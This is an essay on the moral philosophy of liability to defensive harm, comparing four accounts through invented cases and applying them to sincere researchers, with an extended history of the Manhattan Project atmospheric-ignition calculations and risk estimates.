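# Manhattan Project and gain-of-function scientists as test cases for the moral liability of sincere researchers

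## What it means to be liable to defensive harm

Liability to defensive harm is a concept from the ethics of self-defence. A defensive harm is any harm that someone imposes on a person to avert a threat, from an enforced halt or the loss of work to injury or death. A person is liable to such a harm when, in the circumstances, they lack the usual right against it, so that the harm would not wrong them. Philosophers have developed the concept mainly through cases about gunmen, drivers and people falling down wells, and its application to scientists is less familiar. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, exposed many strangers to risk. So did the virologists who made influenza viruses spread more easily in the laboratory, which is known as gain-of-function research. Many of these scientists sincerely believed that their work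 was safe, or that it was dangerous but justified. Some people who now build the most capable AI systems believe the same of their own work.

A hypothetical scientist is about to start an experiment that will kill people in the next town, who have done nothing to lose their right not to be killed. The scientist has checked the safety calculations in good faith and found nothing wrong. An inspector has spotted an error, but there is no time to explain it, and the inspector can prevent the deaths only by wrecking the apparatus, which would destroy ten years of the scientist's work. In a second version of the case, the inspector has to injure the scientist. Whether the inspector wrongs the scientist depends on what a person must have done to lose part of a right, and moral philosophers have at least four accounts of that.

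### Liability, desert and permission

In an interview with Public Ethics Radio, the philosopher Jonathan Quong began with the easiest sort of case, a man set on murdering a woman for her inheritance. Quong said most people's first reaction is that the man has forfeited the protection people normally have, and that she would not wrong him by harming him in self-defence. Some philosophers dislike the word "forfeit". The September 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes one alternative, on which the man's right against harm never covered him in the middle of an attack, so he had nothing to forfeit. On both views, he lacks that right during the attack.

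Defensive harm is distinct from punishment. Jeff McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, separates liability from desert. If someone deserves to die, there is a reason to kill that person even when no one needs to die, but liability gives no such reason. Judith Jarvis Thomson (1991) makes a similar point in *Self-Defense*. A man who hates you is driving a truck at you across a meadow, and you have an anti-tank gun. If you were allowed to fire because he deserved punishment, you could fire even when a shouted warning would stop him, and plainly you may not. Calling a scientist liable to an enforced halt therefore does not imply that the scientist is guilty. Once the apparatus is off, no threat remains to justify doing anything more.

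Moral liability also differs from legal liability. McMahan borrows the term from legal theory and compares his view to strict liability in tort, under which a person pays for damage even without being at fault, but the two match only loosely. He notes that a careful driver whose car goes out of control and injures a pedestrian would escape liability in tort, yet he thinks the same driver is morally liable to defensive killing if nothing else would save the pedestrian's life. Lawmakers also have to consider a rule's effects, not only its justice. A researcher might therefore be morally liable even if the laboratory has every permit it needs, or might break a regulation without posing a threat to anybody.

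For work that endangers large numbers of people, the most important contrast is between liability and a lesser-evil justification. In the standard example, an engineer can turn a runaway trolley away from five people and on to a side track, where it will kill one workman. If the engineer may turn it, it is because this prevents far greater harm, even though it infringes the workman's right not to be killed. Because the workman still has that right, the harm prevented must be much greater than the harm done, and many people think he would have a claim to compensation. Someone who is liable to defensive harm has lost the right against it, so the harm prevented doesn't have to be much greater, and they have no claim to compensation.

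With a whole town at stake, the inspector could probably rely on the lesser-evil justification alone, since wrecked apparatus is a small harm beside many deaths, whatever rights the scientist keeps. Liability still affects whether the scientist may resist and who owes what to whom afterwards. It matters more when the danger is less certain or when stopping it would do more harm, because the difference between the harms may then be too small for a lesser-evil justification.

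Liability also does not by itself make it permissible to use force. The legal philosopher Victor Tadros treats it as one important step in an argument that harming someone is permissible all things considered. Two further requirements must be met.

Necessity requires that no less harmful means would avert the threat well enough. On one influential proposal, a defender comparing the options may give harm to a liable person less weight than harm to anyone else. The comparison also depends on how likely each option is to succeed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a victim who has a nine-in-ten chance of surviving by killing an attacker and a one-in-ten chance by breaking the attacker's arm. Killing probably counts as necessary in that case, but perhaps not if breaking the arm would work seven times in ten.

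Proportionality requires that the harm done in defence not be excessive for the good achieved. Someone about to slap you is not liable to be killed, even if killing them is the only way to avoid the slap. Following McMahan, philosophers often divide the requirement in two. Narrow proportionality limits the harm that a defender may do to people who are liable to some harm. Wide proportionality requires the good to be large enough to justify harm to people who are not liable at all. If a laboratory were forced to close, these people might include a technician who loses a job or a patient waiting for a treatment.

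Philosophers disagree about whether necessity is part of liability or a separate test. Internalists, including McMahan, think a person is liable only to the least harmful means of averting the threat, so unnecessary force wrongs even a murderous attacker. Externalists think liability depends on what the person has done, and that unnecessary force is wrong for some other reason. If an inspector uses force to stop an experiment that he could have stopped with a telephone call, both sides agree that he acts wrongly, but they disagree about whether he wrongs the scientist.

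Defensive harm can also be permissible when its target is not liable to it. Quong and several others hold that each of us may give our own life extra weight, and may therefore sometimes kill a threatening person who has forfeited no rights. Philosophers call this an agent-relative prerogative. It belongs to the person in danger and perhaps to those close to them. It is not clear that a stranger who wants to step in has it too, and the people in a position to stop dangerous research are usually strangers to those at risk.

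### Three invented cases

The accounts of liability differ most clearly in cases where one of two innocent people will die and somebody has to decide which.

In McMahan's Conscientious Driver example, a person keeps a car in good repair and always drives carefully. One day, freak circumstances send the car out of control towards a pedestrian, who will die unless she blows it up with an explosive device, killing the driver.

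In another of McMahan's cases, the Mistaken Homeowner, a man's car breaks down in a remote place. He does not know that his identical twin, a notorious murderer, has escaped from prison and may be hiding in the area. He knocks at the nearest house to ask to use the telephone. The homeowner, who has heard about the escape, mistakes him for the murderer and attacks him with a knife. The visitor can save himself only by killing the homeowner.

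The Falling Person case goes back to Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Wind sweeps someone down a well toward a person trapped at the bottom with a ray gun. Unless the trapped person fires, the falling person will crush them to death and survive.

Like many sincere researchers, the driver and the homeowner act permissibly in the evidence-relative sense, which depends on the evidence they had, but not in the fact-relative sense, which depends on how things really were. The driver's trip was permissible in the evidence-relative sense because nothing suggested that the car would fail, but nobody who knew what was going to happen could have justified setting out. Neither standard applies to the falling person, who does not act at all. Someone who sincerely believes a safety argument that the available evidence does not support may fail even the evidence-relative test.

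### Blame as the condition

On the most restrictive account, only blameworthy people are liable. In *Culpable Aggression*, Kimberly Kessler Ferzan (2012) gives two ways an aggressor can meet this condition in lethal cases. In the first, the aggressor forms an intention to kill the defender purposefully, knowingly or recklessly, has no justification or excuse, and will kill the defender unless the defender kills first. In the second, the aggressor purposefully, knowingly or recklessly acts in a way that they are aware may make the defender believe all this, again without justification or excuse, as when a bluffer waves an unloaded gun. In either case, the defender does not wrong the aggressor by using force intended to repel the perceived attack.

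The reasoning is that people lose rights through their own bad conduct. For Ferzan, this loss means that the defender may kill as many culpable aggressors as necessary, third parties may help only the defender, and nobody owes the aggressors compensation. These heavy consequences are easier to accept if they fall only on the culpable. In *Mortal Mistakes*, Lars Christie (2022) adds that the culpability account gives people robust control over their liability, since acting permissibly on justified beliefs never makes them liable.

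The driver, the homeowner and the falling person are all blameless, so on this account none of them is liable. Whether sincere researchers are liable depends largely on what counts as blame. Ferzan's list includes recklessness, which in ordinary legal usage involves awareness of a risk, but not negligence. Quong, describing the same family of views, includes negligence, so a researcher who never noticed a danger but should have would count as blameworthy.

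Many people balk at the verdict on the homeowner because the visitor at the door has done nothing, and yet, as McMahan reads Ferzan, violence against a morally innocent threatener can be excused but never justified. Christie replies that the homeowner seems less innocent than the example stipulates. A person who hears that a killer is loose would normally lock the door, and lunging at an unarmed stranger because he matches a description seems rash. Christie also replies that the agent-relative prerogative may permit the visitor to fight back even if the homeowner is not liable to defensive harm.

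The second reply is plausible for the visitor but helps a passer-by less. Quong presses the point with an example in which soldiers are tricked into attacking civilians they believe are terrorists. He finds it obvious that peacekeepers who know the truth should stop the soldiers, even if more soldiers would die than civilians would be saved. Christie answers that other features of the example may influence this intuition, because many people think it worse to harm civilians than soldiers in any case, and because peacekeepers have a duty to intervene. That is a fair criticism of the example, but on the culpability account third parties still have no liability-based justification for harming blameless threateners. The inspector facing an honest and careful scientist would have to justify harming the scientist as the lesser evil.

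### Threatening a right, blameless or not

Thomson argues that you may kill someone in self-defense even if he is not to blame for the threat he poses. You may blow up the truck when the driver hates you. Thomson thinks you may still do so if a villain has injected the driver with a drug that makes him temporarily crazy, so that he is not at fault at all, and she calls the opposite opinion "excessively high-minded". She then considers a case without aggression. You are lying on your deck when a villain pushes a fat man off the cliff above. His fall will kill you and leave him unhurt, unless you shift your awning so that he slides past you to his death on the road. She thinks you may shift it. If she is right, neither malice nor attack can explain the permission, because the fat man is guilty of neither.

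Her own explanation runs in four steps, which apply to all three men:

1. In the circumstances, you have a right that he not kill you.
2. If he does kill you, he will therefore violate that right.
3. He will kill you unless you kill him.
4. So he lacks a right, in the circumstances, that you not kill him.

People tend to resist the second step because violating a right sounds like something one does on purpose, or at least through one's own fault. Thomson replies that the drugged driver has a complete excuse for killing you but no permission to do so. His lacking permission means that you have a claim against him that he not kill you. But a bystander whose death would save you is not about to violate any of your rights, and so keeps their own right not to be killed.

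On the causal account, all three people in the examples are liable. The same explanation covers murderers, the insane and the unlucky, and it matches a widespread feeling that one may defend oneself against any of them.

Critics object that Thomson's view covers too much. If violating a right requires neither fault nor agency, it is hard to see why a person falling down a well violates a right when a falling stone does not. One reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy develops from a suggestion by Frances Kamm, is to restrict the view to moral agents, since only they have duties. A moral agent can fail in a duty without exercising any agency, as when someone promises to meet a friend for lunch and forgets. This answers the objection about the stone but does less to solve another problem. Thomson wants to forbid killing an innocent person who is merely blocking your escape from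 a fire. But if someone who blocks it maliciously is liable, and violating a right requires neither malice nor agency, the innocent blocker should be liable too.

Under the causal account, a scientist's sincerity, care, good evidence and good intentions are irrelevant to liability, which depends only on whether the work will in fact violate someone's rights. But Thomson argues about threats that are certain, and expressly leaves open what to say when the harm is only more or less probable, as it nearly always is in dangerous research.

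### Knowingly taking a risk

McMahan and Michael Otsuka defend a position between these two, on which a person can be liable without being at fault. In McMahan's formulation, the basis of liability is moral responsibility for a threat of unjust harm, through an action that lacks objective (fact-relative) justification. A harm is unjust if the victim is not liable to it and has not consented to it. Otsuka counts people as responsible if they are of sound mind, in control of their actions, and aware that what they are doing is dangerous.

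The falling person controls nothing and so is not liable. The homeowner is liable because he chose to attack a man with a knife. More surprisingly, the driver is also liable, because he chose to set "a couple of tons of steel rolling" knowing there was a very small chance it would go out of control.

The rationale is fairness in distributing a harm that somebody has to bear. Both people could have avoided the conflict, since the pedestrian could have stayed at home, but the driver engaged in an activity that imposes risks on others and is responsible when the harm occurs. McMahan admits that this moral difference between them is slight, but it decides who should bear the harm because they cannot share a death. If they could share the harm, with each suffering a lesser injury, he thinks the pedestrian might have to accept her part and would wrong the driver by killing him.

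A good motive does not remove liability. Suppose the vehicle is an ambulance on its way to an accident. McMahan doubts that anyone could draw a line that exempts its driver but not someone driving to the shops, because there are many cases in between, such as a parent taking a child to the doctor, an owner taking a sick dog to the vet, and a philosopher driving to a colloquium. Reaching the accident would also not be important enough to justify knowingly killing a pedestrian on the way. Scientists who work for the good of humanity are in roughly the ambulance driver's position, unless the good is so great that it justifies the harm.

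Foresight may settle questions of liability that motive does not. McMahan describes a man whose mobile phone a villain has secretly wired to a bomb. The man will kill someone when he presses the button, yet he seems no more responsible than the person in the well. McMahan argues that this is because phoning, unlike driving, is not a type of act that carries risk to others. He therefore counts a person who poses a threat as responsible if the act is of a type that imposes risk, or if the person ought to have foreseen a non-negligible risk of serious unjust harm. This is looser than Otsuka's requirement of awareness. The difference matters for researchers who are convinced that an experiment is safe, because they may be unaware of any danger while doing a type of work that everyone knows can be dangerous.

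Susanne Burri (2020), in *Morally Permissible Risk Imposition and Liability to Defensive Harm*, shows that it is hard to define which harms are foreseeable. If a harm is foreseeable only when it would come as no surprise, the careful driver could not foresee the harm she causes, but if it is foreseeable whenever one can imagine it, the bomb in the phone is foreseeable too. Burri therefore calls an activity foreseeably risky when people may engage in it only if they observe certain duties of care. Drivers have to stay sober, take training and slow down in the rain, whereas people turning on a light at home have no such duties. By that test, most dangerous laboratory work is foreseeably risky because it is subject to safety procedures, even if a researcher thinks those procedures excessive.

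The most common objection to the responsibility account is that it makes people liable to be killed on too slight a basis. The protection against being killed is about as weighty as any moral protection, yet the driver loses it through an ordinary trip and extraordinarily bad luck. Seth Lazar has argued this, and asked why the driver and pedestrian should not toss a coin to decide who survives. The objection is stronger when a person's evidence suggests that they have a duty to act. If the homeowner believes, on good evidence, that a child-killer is at the door and a child is asleep upstairs, attacking hardly seems like an optional risk.

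Defenders answer that someone must suffer the harm, and that the driver, however slightly responsible, is more responsible than the pedestrian. This is a reasonable way to choose between two people, but Burri doubts that it is enough to show that one of them has lost a right. Burri argues that holding people to the consequences of their choices is fair only if they knew what burdens they would face, they chose against a background of real equality of opportunity, and there are independent moral reasons for attaching those burdens to those choices. Burri concludes that if liability is supposed to work the same way in just and unjust societies, culpability is the more plausible basis for it.

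In McMahan's version, blame still affects how much harm a person is liable to. A culpable threatener is liable to more harm than a blameless one, so an honest and careful researcher, if liable at all, would be liable to less than a careless one. Quong rejects this reduction for lesser blame. If two muggers are about to commit the same violent assault, and one is under mild pressure from other people, Quong finds it odd to suppose that the other mugger's victim may use more force. In his view, the limit on defensive force depends on the importance of the threatened right.

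### Treating people as if they lacked rights

Quong agrees with McMahan about the homeowner but disagrees about the driver. On his moral-status account, from *The Morality of Defensive Force* (2020), a person is liable for an act if its evidence-relative permissibility depends on the assumption that someone else lacks a moral right, and that other person in fact has the right and so faces a threat or apparent threat to it. Quong reasons that acting as if someone has fewer claims than other people is a grave matter, so whoever does it should bear the consequences of being wrong, even if the mistake was reasonable.

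The homeowner fits the description. Nobody may stab a visitor, and the only thing that could make it permissible here is that the visitor has lost the ordinary right not to be stabbed. He has not. The driver's permission has a different source. Quong argues that people have no right that others refrain from careful driving, so a careful driver does not treat anyone as lacking a right that they actually have. The practice of careful driving is permissible, despite the deaths it predictably causes, because it meets three conditions:

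1. The risks do not fall disproportionately on some groups rather than others.
2. The harms are incidental, meaning that they are side effects and neither the aim of the activity nor a means to it.
3. The benefits that everyone gets from the practice are large enough to make the risk acceptable.

On the third condition, Quong points out that people without cars also benefit from lifts, buses, deliveries and an economy that depends on roads. He infers that a single trip is permissible from the merits of the general practice, an inference Helen Frowe disputes. He treats abnormally risky activities, such as keeping tigers, separately, and thinks they are permissible only if there is some arrangement for sharing the resulting burdens fairly. The three conditions do not protect reckless drivers, who are liable because they impose a risk that would be permissible only if the people exposed to it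 were liable to it.

Honest belief does not affect liability in this account. Christie finds that liability in Quong's variations on the homeowner case depends entirely on the evidence. A homeowner who has good evidence that the man at the door is a guilty attacker, but believes for no good reason that he is an innocent victim of drugs, is still liable. If the evidence itself points to a drugged innocent, the homeowner is not liable, because the justification would then be the agent-relative prerogative, which does not assume that the visitor has lost any right. A sincere researcher's liability would likewise depend on what the evidence supported, and what sort of permission it supported.

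In a 2026 article discussed in the latest revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Clark objected that the moral-status account exempts too many people from liability. People can be mistaken about whether their act endangers anyone, and Clark thinks such a mistake can make them liable, just as a mistake about rights can. They can also wrongly believe they have a lesser-evil justification. Someone who relies on that justification accepts that the victim has a right, so they do not treat the victim as lacking it and are not liable on Quong's account.

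Christie gives an example of the second gap. A man sees what looks like five people trapped in the path of a trolley. Without regard for them, he diverts it onto a side track solely to kill a woman he hates. The five were never in danger. His evidence would have justified diverting the trolley as the lesser evil, and that permission does not depend on the woman lacking any right. Under the moral-status account, the man therefore keeps his own rights.

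Quong's general answer to such worries is that it would be unreasonable to hold an agent liable because an act turned out badly if the justification for the act gave everyone's claims their proper weight. The victim also keeps the prerogative of self-defence, and so is not helpless. This answer has some appeal in the driver's case but little in the case of the man at the trolley, who did not give the woman's claims their proper weight, even though the justification his evidence provided did. Outsiders, who lack the prerogative, are again left without a liability-based reason to intervene. The two kinds of mistake that Clark lists are the two that sincere researchers are most likely to make, so Clark and Quong are in effect already disagreeing about scientists.

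### Mistakes about facts and mistakes about rights

The four accounts give these verdicts on the invented cases:

| Account | Conscientious Driver | Mistaken Homeowner | Falling Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Causal | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Responsibility | Liable | Liable | Not liable |
| Moral-status | Not liable | Liable | Not liable |

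These verdicts concern only liability. Quong thinks the prerogative permits the pedestrian to kill the driver and the driver to fight back. Renée Jørgensen Bolinger argues that some reasonable mistakes in self-defence do not violate the apparent attacker's rights, because everyone is entitled to a fair distribution of the risk of suffering unjust harm. If the homeowner's mistake is one of those, the visitor's rights are not under threat, and all three verdicts of "liable" in the middle column lose their support.

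The people in all three cases would do the killing themselves, whereas scientists often contribute to a threat that someone else carries out. Even so, sincere researchers differ from one another in much the same way as the driver and the homeowner.

Some researchers thought their work was safe and did not see themselves as exposing strangers to serious danger. Any mistake they made was about facts, such as the size of a risk, the behaviour of a material or the strength of a containment system. If their belief was well founded, they are not blameworthy, so they are not liable on the culpability account. Nor are they liable on the moral-status account, though Clark objects. On the causal account, they are liable if the work was in fact going to violate someone's rights. On the responsibility account, their liability depends on whether they resemble the driver, who knew that driving carries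 a risk, or the man with the rigged phone, who had no reason to suspect any risk.

Other researchers knew that their work was dangerous and thought it justified. Any mistake they made was about reasons or rights, specifically what they were entitled to do to people they knew they were endangering. That mistake may rest on a factual one, as it does for the homeowner, who is wrong about the visitor's rights because he is wrong about who the visitor is. These researchers meet the responsibility account's awareness requirement, so the remaining question is whether their work was justified. If it was justified in the fact-relative sense, McMahan holds that they are not liable, though they may still wrong the people they harm. Some other philosophers think that threatening unjust harm is enough for liability, even when the threat is justified. If the work was not justified, the responsibility account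 makes the researchers liable, while on the culpability account their liability depends on whether they were to blame for believing that it was.

On Quong's account, researchers' liability also depends on their justification for the work. They are liable, like the homeowner, if their case for it wrongly assumed that the people at risk had lost their rights, as one might think of soldiers in an unjust war. They are not liable if their evidence supported a lesser-evil justification, which grants those people their rights but counts the danger to them as the smaller evil. This holds even if the greater evil was never going to happen.

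## The atmospheric-ignition calculations, 1942 to 1946

In the summer of 1942, physicists met at the University of California, Berkeley, to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, raised the possibility that the explosion would set fire to the Earth's atmosphere. His colleagues investigated and concluded that it would not. When the Manhattan Project tested its first bomb in the New Mexico desert in July 1945, in the Trinity test, the air did not burn, and later measurements helped to explain why. The physicists sincerely and correctly believed that their work was safe in this one respect, though whether they should have built the bomb at all is a separate question. The episode, which people now often cite in arguments about AI, is a harder test for theories of liability than the careful driver or the mistaken homeowner, because the danger that worried Teller never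 existed.

### What the physicists knew before the Trinity test

An atomic bomb releases energy by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as those of uranium. Light nuclei can release energy by fusing, but they repel one another electrically, so they fuse readily only at enormous temperatures. Teller hoped to use the heat of a fission bomb to start fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and so make a far more powerful weapon. As Wiescher and Langanke explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024), the physicists worried that the heat might also start fusion between nuclei of nitrogen, which makes up most of the air, or reactions between nitrogen and the hydrogen in water vapour.

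J. Robert Oppenheimer, who became director of the Los Alamos laboratory, took the matter seriously enough to travel by train to see Arthur Compton at his lakeside holiday house in Michigan. Compton headed the Chicago laboratory developing reactors to make plutonium. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates the visit to July 1943, but Wiescher and Langanke place it in the summer of 1942, which fits better with other physicists' recollections. Compton later wrote that he and Oppenheimer had agreed that further experiments were needed to confirm that the air would not ignite. Work on the bomb continued in the meantime.

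Hans Bethe, who had worked out the main fusion reactions in the sun and later led the theory division at Los Alamos, was never worried. He had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. "I didn't believe it from the first minute," he said in a 1982 interview quoted by Nautilus, adding that in Oppenheimer's place he would not have bothered going to Michigan to see Compton. In Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled that Teller was very quickly convinced, as was Oppenheimer after he returned from the trip. Bethe also credited Teller with putting Emil Konopinski, a skilled theorist, on the problem at Los Alamos.

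Before the test, the physicists had Bethe's estimates, which indicated that neither the temperature nor the pressure of the explosion would be high enough to ignite the atmosphere. They also had a respectable method for calculating how fast nuclei fuse. Teller and George Gamow had applied it to stars in 1938, and Bethe had arrived at it independently. But they had no measurement of how readily two nitrogen nuclei fuse. Wiescher and Langanke conclude that, without such data, nobody could rule ignition out completely.

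The detailed argument people now cite is LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a Los Alamos report by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It was written in 1946, the year after the test, and the government kept it secret until the 1970s. Konopinski had probably done some of the work before the test, but Bethe's account gives no date. David Hawkins, the project's official historian, was also writing after the test when he said in 1947 that "science and common sense" had assured the impossibility of igniting the atmosphere. These documents are good evidence about whether atmospheric nitrogen could ignite, but Bethe's earlier estimates are better evidence of what anyone had reason to believe on the morning of the test.

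### How LA-602 rules out a burning atmosphere

LA-602 compares the rate at which fusion would heat air with the rate at which radiation would cool it. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, the products fly apart at high speed, collide with other nuclei and heat the surrounding air. The hot nuclei also pass energy to electrons, which lose it by emitting X-rays as they swerve past nuclei, a process called *bremsstrahlung* (German for "braking radiation"). Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy escapes. A nuclear fire can spread only if heating is faster than cooling in each new region of air. The ignition temperature is the temperature at which the two rates are equal, if there is one. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller found that cooling exceeded heating at every temperature.

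Because so much was uncertain, the calculations deliberately exaggerated the dangers. They assumed that the products of each reaction deposit all their energy where the reaction occurs. They also assumed that every reaction releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the yield of the most energetic outcome, in which the two nuclei turn into a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle.

They made their most generous assumption about the cross section, the effective size of the target that one nucleus presents to another. They set it at the full geometrical size of the nuclei, about 2 barns (a barn is a unit of area used for atomic nuclei), which assumes that any two nitrogen nuclei that touch will react. In one version of the calculation, they also ignored the electrical repulsion that keeps slow nuclei apart. Physicists had already measured nitrogen's cross sections for reactions with neutrons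 and alpha particles, which peaked at around an eighth of a barn. The three also considered whether an explosion over the sea would raise clouds of steam and so add hydrogen to the air, and found that this could not contribute much.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called the ratio of energy losses to energy gains the "safety factor". It has to stay above 1 for the air to be safe. It is large at low temperatures but falls as the air gets hotter, reaching a minimum of about 1.6 at a little over 10 MeV. (Physicists often express temperature as an energy, and 10 MeV corresponds to more than 100 billion degrees.) They found this decline disquieting. The calculation rested on a guess about the cross section, and 1.6 would be a thin margin if that guess had not been so pessimistic.

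No bomb of the time could have heated enough air to that temperature. If the heated region is too small, the products of fusion escape before giving up their energy, and the reaction dies out. The region would have to exceed 1,000 cubic metres. That much air contains about 4 × 10²⁸ nuclei, and bringing them to a temperature of 10 MeV takes about 6 × 10²⁹ MeV, even if the electrons absorb nothing. Since the fission of a kilogram of bomb material releases about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV, the bomb would have to fission more than a tonne of it and put all the energy into that air. The 20-kiloton Trinity explosion came from the fission of about a kilogram.

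Teller, however, was thinking about much larger bombs. He and his two colleagues noted that a deuterium bomb might be more dangerous than a fission bomb because it would lose less of its energy to radiation. For bombs large enough to heat the required volume of air, they also relied on Compton scattering, in which X-rays escaping a large mass of hot air collide with fast electrons and carry off extra energy. They calculated that this would quench the reaction before it travelled far. But they warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might cause catastrophic damage worldwide through shock and radioactive contamination.

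The report's abstract is worded more confidently than its ending. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the abstract's claim that Compton scattering "will make a chain reaction in air impossible". On the last page, the three physicists concluded that it would be "unreasonable to expect" nitrogen fusion to spread. They left open a "distant probability" that the air could burn in some more complicated way than they had modelled. They called further work highly desirable because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

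In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator to measure these reactions. Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists who took the measurements, recalled that for security reasons nobody told them directly why the data were wanted. Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen nuclei fused less readily than was assumed in LA-602. They add that a nuclear explosion heats the air only to a few million degrees, a temperature at which nitrogen nuclei very rarely overcome their mutual repulsion. The largest bomb ever tested, a 50-megaton Soviet device in 1961, did not come near igniting the air.

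LA-602 had therefore erred on the side of caution, as intended. However, three capable physicists writing about the effects of bombs on nitrogen had left out a reaction that had a global effect, though no bearing on ignition. Neutrons from nuclear explosions turn atmospheric nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14, and by the 1960s weapons tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the air.

### Compton's three in a million

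The public learned of the ignition question mainly from an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Buck reported that Compton had decided not to go ahead if the chance of destroying the world was greater than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Compton also told her that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. The two statements are hard to reconcile, since anyone who held the second without qualification would not have accepted any risk.

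The origin of the number is also unclear. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that LA-602 contains no estimate of the probability of catastrophe and nothing from which to derive one. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and called it far too large. Bethe had already written that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible" in response to the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley, who had repeated Buck's story in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1975.

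Kent nevertheless thinks that Compton probably said it. Compton never corrected Buck, although he had good reason to deny having gambled with the future of humanity. Nautilus is more doubtful about the whole interview, because many of its quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, almost word for word. Compton's silence is only modest evidence, because he died in 1962, while LA-602 was still secret, and could not easily have set out the calculations in public. If he did give the figure, it is evidence of how much risk one senior scientist was prepared to accept, not of how likely the air was to burn.

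Roughly 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945. A three-in-a-million chance of killing all of them gives an expected death toll of

0.000003 × 2,300,000,000 = 6,900.

This is an average over many imaginary repetitions of the gamble, in almost all of which nobody dies. It leaves out everyone who would have been born later, and it doesn't reflect that many of the people at risk lived in countries that had no part in the war and were never asked. If those omissions are ignored, a bomb that ended the war even one day sooner might seem worth the risk, because the Second World War killed something like 60 million people in six years, or more than 20,000 a day.

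Kent took up Compton's figure because of a later dispute about particle colliders. Around 2000, two groups of physicists examined the fear that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven, in New York state, might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the whole Earth into an exotic form of matter. Both groups had theoretical reasons to dismiss the idea, but they also suggested that astronomical evidence was reassuring enough by itself, since cosmic rays have bombarded the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. Kent objected that the upper bounds on the risk they drew from this evidence were far too high. One group's main bound, two in 100 million, was compatible with 120 expected deaths, and the other's most conservative bound with 60,000. In the first version of its paper, the second group described a bound of about one in 10,000 as leaving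 "a comfortable margin of error", but it withdrew this language after Kent criticised it. Kent argued, by comparison with established policy on radiation hazards, that the risk should be no higher than about one in 10¹⁵ a year. He wanted acceptable limits to be agreed in advance, with help from experts who had no stake in the experiment. His criticism also applies fairly to Compton, who, however sincere, appears to have chosen his limit himself.

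### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Even if Bethe was right that ignition had no probability at all, people deciding whether to test the bomb also had to consider the chance that he was mistaken. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg develop this point in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). An argument that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely tells us its probability only on the assumption that the argument is sound. The full probability has two parts:

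P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if the argument is flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose that a sound argument would make ignition strictly impossible, so that the first part is zero. Suppose also that the argument has one chance in 1,000 of containing a serious flaw, and that if it does, there is one chance in 100 that the air will burn. The total is then 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. That is more than three times Compton's reported limit, and for the population of 1945 it comes to 23,000 expected deaths. To get below Compton's limit with the other numbers unchanged, the chance of a serious flaw would have to be under three in 10,000. Few people could honestly claim that much confidence in a new and complicated calculation. Weapon designers at the same laboratory made a serious error of this kind before the Castle Bravo test of 1954.

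These inputs are invented, and for Trinity they are probably much too pessimistic. An error in the ignition argument could matter only if it understated the danger by more than the deliberate exaggeration overstated it. The separate argument about volume left a gap of about a thousandfold, and it depended mostly on how much energy a bomb releases, which the physicists understood far better than nitrogen fusion. Still, the chance of error was not zero. On the evidence available in 1945, the physicists were imposing a very small risk on everyone alive and needed to justify it, even though a physicist with perfect knowledge would have seen no risk.

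### Liability when there was no danger

Suppose someone at Los Alamos had tried to stop the Trinity test by force, solely for fear of igniting the atmosphere. On the causal account, the physicists were not liable to that force. *In defense of no one*, by Bowen and James Goodrich (2025), quotes Thomson's explanation that you may kill a threatening person because that person "will otherwise violate your rights". The physicists could not ignite the air, so they were not going to violate anyone's rights by doing so. The responsibility account gives the same answer, since there was no threat of unjust harm for them to be responsible for. Bowen and Goodrich propose a looser condition, on which a person who poses a threat can be liable for acting wrongly even if the act would wrong nobody in particular, but this condition still requires a threat.

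Being put at risk is arguably itself a harm, whatever happens afterwards, though this is more plausible for some risks than for others. If someone spins the cylinder of a revolver with one bullet in it, fires at you and you survive, another spin might have killed you. But a million repetitions of Trinity would not have ignited the air once, because the laws of physics were the same at every test. Any probability that Compton had in mind could describe only the limits of what physicists knew. People may reasonably resent a stranger's willingness to gamble with their lives even when the gamble could not have been lost, but defensive harm requires a danger to avert.

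Stopping the physicists might still have been permissible. If an army officer had heard about Teller's worry but not Bethe's answer, delaying the test by a day might have been justified, relative to that evidence, as the lesser evil, because all of humanity would have seemed to be at risk. Because the physicists were not liable, the officer would still have infringed whatever rights they had against being stopped, and might have owed them something afterwards. Using force would also have been hard to defend when a conversation with Bethe could have settled the question.

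### People who only seem dangerous

Philosophers have found it hard to maintain that liability always requires a real threat. In *Causation and Liability to Defensive Harm*, Christie argues that a person can be liable without causing any part of a threat. In a case the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts from him, five riflemen are about to execute a prisoner of war unjustly. One rifle holds live rounds and the others hold blanks, but none of the five knows which is which. The prisoner can escape by shooting any one of them, since the rest will then run away. It seems hardly worse for him to shoot a man whose rifle holds blanks than to shoot the one with live rounds.

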